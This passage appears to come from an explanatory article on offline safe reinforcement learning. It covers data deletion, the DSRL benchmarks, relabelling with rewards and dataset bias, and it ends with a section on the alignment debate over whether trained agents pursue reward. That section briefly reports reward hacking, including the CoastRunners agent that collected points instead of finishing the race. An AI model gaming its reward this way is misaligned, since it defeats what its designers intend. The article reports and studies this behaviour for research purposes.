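Deletion can also leave the learner without any complete safe route. The corollary requires that some safe policy can stay within the remaining data. No such policy exists if every recorded route crosses the wet patch and no recording shows the robot waiting safely. The learner then has to leave the data somewhere, and the theorem doesn't determine where. This might explain the failures on the circle tasks. A simple first check would be to count the episodes without any cost in those datasets.

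### Stricter tests

The 16 datasets belong to a larger collection called DSRL, which newer work uses with lower cost limits. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) limits total cost to 10 per episode on its SafetyGymnasium tasks. None of the ATAC and PSPI results above would count as safe under that limit, and neither would the best results from specialised methods. However, many of the specialised methods take the limit as a setting and might do better if given a lower one.

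FOCAL, the method in that paper, combines behaviour regularisation with information about whether each state is feasible, roughly whether a safe continuation exists from there. The paper points out that the benchmark limits only the average cost per episode, so a good score doesn't show that a policy is safe in every state. For example, a policy with a cost of 0 in 80% of episodes and 50 in the other 20% has an average cost of 10, which just meets the limit.

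*OSIL* (2026) therefore also reports the average cost of the worst 20% of runs, which would be 50 in this example. It keeps recordings marked as undesirable, rather than deleting them, and uses them to infer which behaviour is unsafe. This gives the network examples of hazardous states, so it doesn't have to extrapolate their value from nearby safe states.

*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) is closer to the test by Li and colleagues because it selects safe data before training. It selects the data using preference labels and tries to certify that the result is safe. If it can't, it returns a conservative selection explicitly marked as uncertified. Its experiments cover 15 DSRL tasks and include two controls that the 2023 test lacked. One is BC trained only on data that the true cost labels mark as safe, which shows how well imitation alone can perform. The other is a random selection of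 the same size, which separates the benefit of choosing safe data from the effect of having less data.

Choosing settings by measured cost is another weakness that matters more outside a simulator, because finding out which of four settings are unsafe on a real robot could mean running the unsafe ones. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which trains policies for different cost budgets, evaluates the final policy after a fixed number of training steps and notes that standard DSRL baselines don't assume access to a simulator during training.

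### When the data favour the wrong behaviour

Learning from safe data alone has an ethical advantage. Li and colleagues point out that nobody would have to harm patients or write hateful text to provide examples of what to avoid. But they warn that a learner that stays close to its data can reproduce gender or racial bias, and that relabelling the data with a different reward can't easily remove it. They recommend that people who publish datasets explain how they collected and cleaned them.

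This warning is consistent with their result that a correct reward is enough, because that result assumes that the data cover an optimal policy. Suppose a robot arm puts cups on a shelf, and in all 500 recordings it carries the cup over an open laptop. The designer later decides this is too risky and relabels the data with −1 for every step above the laptop. If each crossing takes ten steps, the new labels lower the value of every recorded route by about the same amount, so the ranking of the routes hardly changes. A detour around the laptop would be better, but it isn't in the data.

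The designer has to add recordings of the detour, because a harsher penalty wouldn't help. With γ = 0.99, ten steps of crossing at −1 each reduce the discounted return by about 9.6, while the unrecorded detour's value in the ATAC code can be as low as −200. With a penalty of −10, the crossing reduces the return by about 96, but the lowest possible value for the detour also falls to −2,000, because it depends on the worst label in the data.

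If 1% of the recordings already take the detour, relabelling can help, but how much it helps depends on the learner. Suppose the new labels make the detour's Q-value 2 higher than the crossing's. AWR's exact solution at a temperature of 1 then raises the probability of the detour from 1% to only 7%. A difference of 4 raises it to 36%. A learner constrained only by whether an action appears in the data, not by how often, could switch to the detour completely if it had enough examples to estimate the detour's value.

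In the simulated hopper task, if the data include falls recorded as terminal states, falling over counts as staying in the data. Correct rewards can still lead the learner to prefer hopping, because the data also show hopping and a robot that falls loses all later rewards. When every reward is zero, falling and hopping have the same value, and the learner has no reason to prefer hopping because both are in the data.

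The same distinction matters for social bias. If a hospital rarely offered a treatment to one group of patients, better labels could still show that it worked for them, but if it never offered the treatment, relabelling the existing records cannot show how those patients would have responded. Li and colleagues make the general point on their website that what the data leave out matters as much as what they include.

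### What the result suggests about reward and goals

The finding has also entered a debate among AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. They disagree about whether a system trained with a reward will end up pursuing that reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and also reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Given that choice, a reward optimizer trained to eat pizza would take the reward and leave the pizza. A note added in September 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which use rewards to set how strongly to reinforce the actions the network has just taken.

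A commenter on Turner's later essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* described offline RL as "surprisingly stable and robust to reward misspecification". The commenter blamed most known cases of reward hacking on online training, including that of a program that learned to collect points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners instead of finishing the race. In the commenter's view, alignment researchers should have paid more attention to the instability of online learning and less to the idea that RL produces agents. A related argument, made with direct reference to the result by Li and colleagues, is that a network learns more from the actions taken during training than from the reward function.

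Others in the discussion objected that RL algorithms are designed to maximise reward. One argued that if a system would be unsafe when training works perfectly, imperfect training is unlikely to make it safe. Another partly agreed, but noted that two errors can cancel out, because the best policy for a wrong reward may be bad while the policy that training finds is better. The same commenter added that nobody should assume without an argument that this will happen. Positive data bias is one such argument for offline learners, but it depends on the dataset.

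The reward can still matter under the theory of Li and colleagues. They say that the incentive to stay in the data can sometimes override the pursuit of reward, but a pessimistic learner still maximises the recorded reward among the policies that stay there. When the data leave a real choice between policies, the labels can determine which policy is learned, as they did on halfcheetah-medium-expert.

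The hopper result is hard to interpret under Turner's definition. ATAC kept the robot hopping despite reversed labels, so the policy, judging by its behaviour, pursued the task rather than the reward. But the falls had been deleted from the data, so the policy may have forgone the reward only because the data contained no evidence that it was available. ATAC also learns a value function from fixed data, and Turner's note doesn't cover such methods.

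Another dispute is about whether systems that plan maximise reward directly. A commenter argued that programs like AlphaGo, which search through possible future moves, do. Turner replied that combining such a search with a learned evaluation of positions doesn't mean the whole system pursues the reward signal. It might pursue something that correlated with reward in training, such as capturing pieces. The response was that a long enough search corrects errors in the evaluation and converges on the true reward. The experiments by Li and colleagues can't settle this, because none of the five learners they tested plans with a model of the environment.

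Another objection in the discussion is that the robustness comes from not trying anything new. A learner avoids untested actions because the data don't show that they lead to anything good, but people want AI systems to develop new abilities. The objector concluded that this kind of training probably won't produce the most capable systems, so its robustness offers limited reassurance about them. Another commenter replied that the hopper learned to keep hopping even though many of its recordings end in a fall. This behaviour is only modestly new, because the recordings already show the robot hopping and the policy learned to do it for longer.
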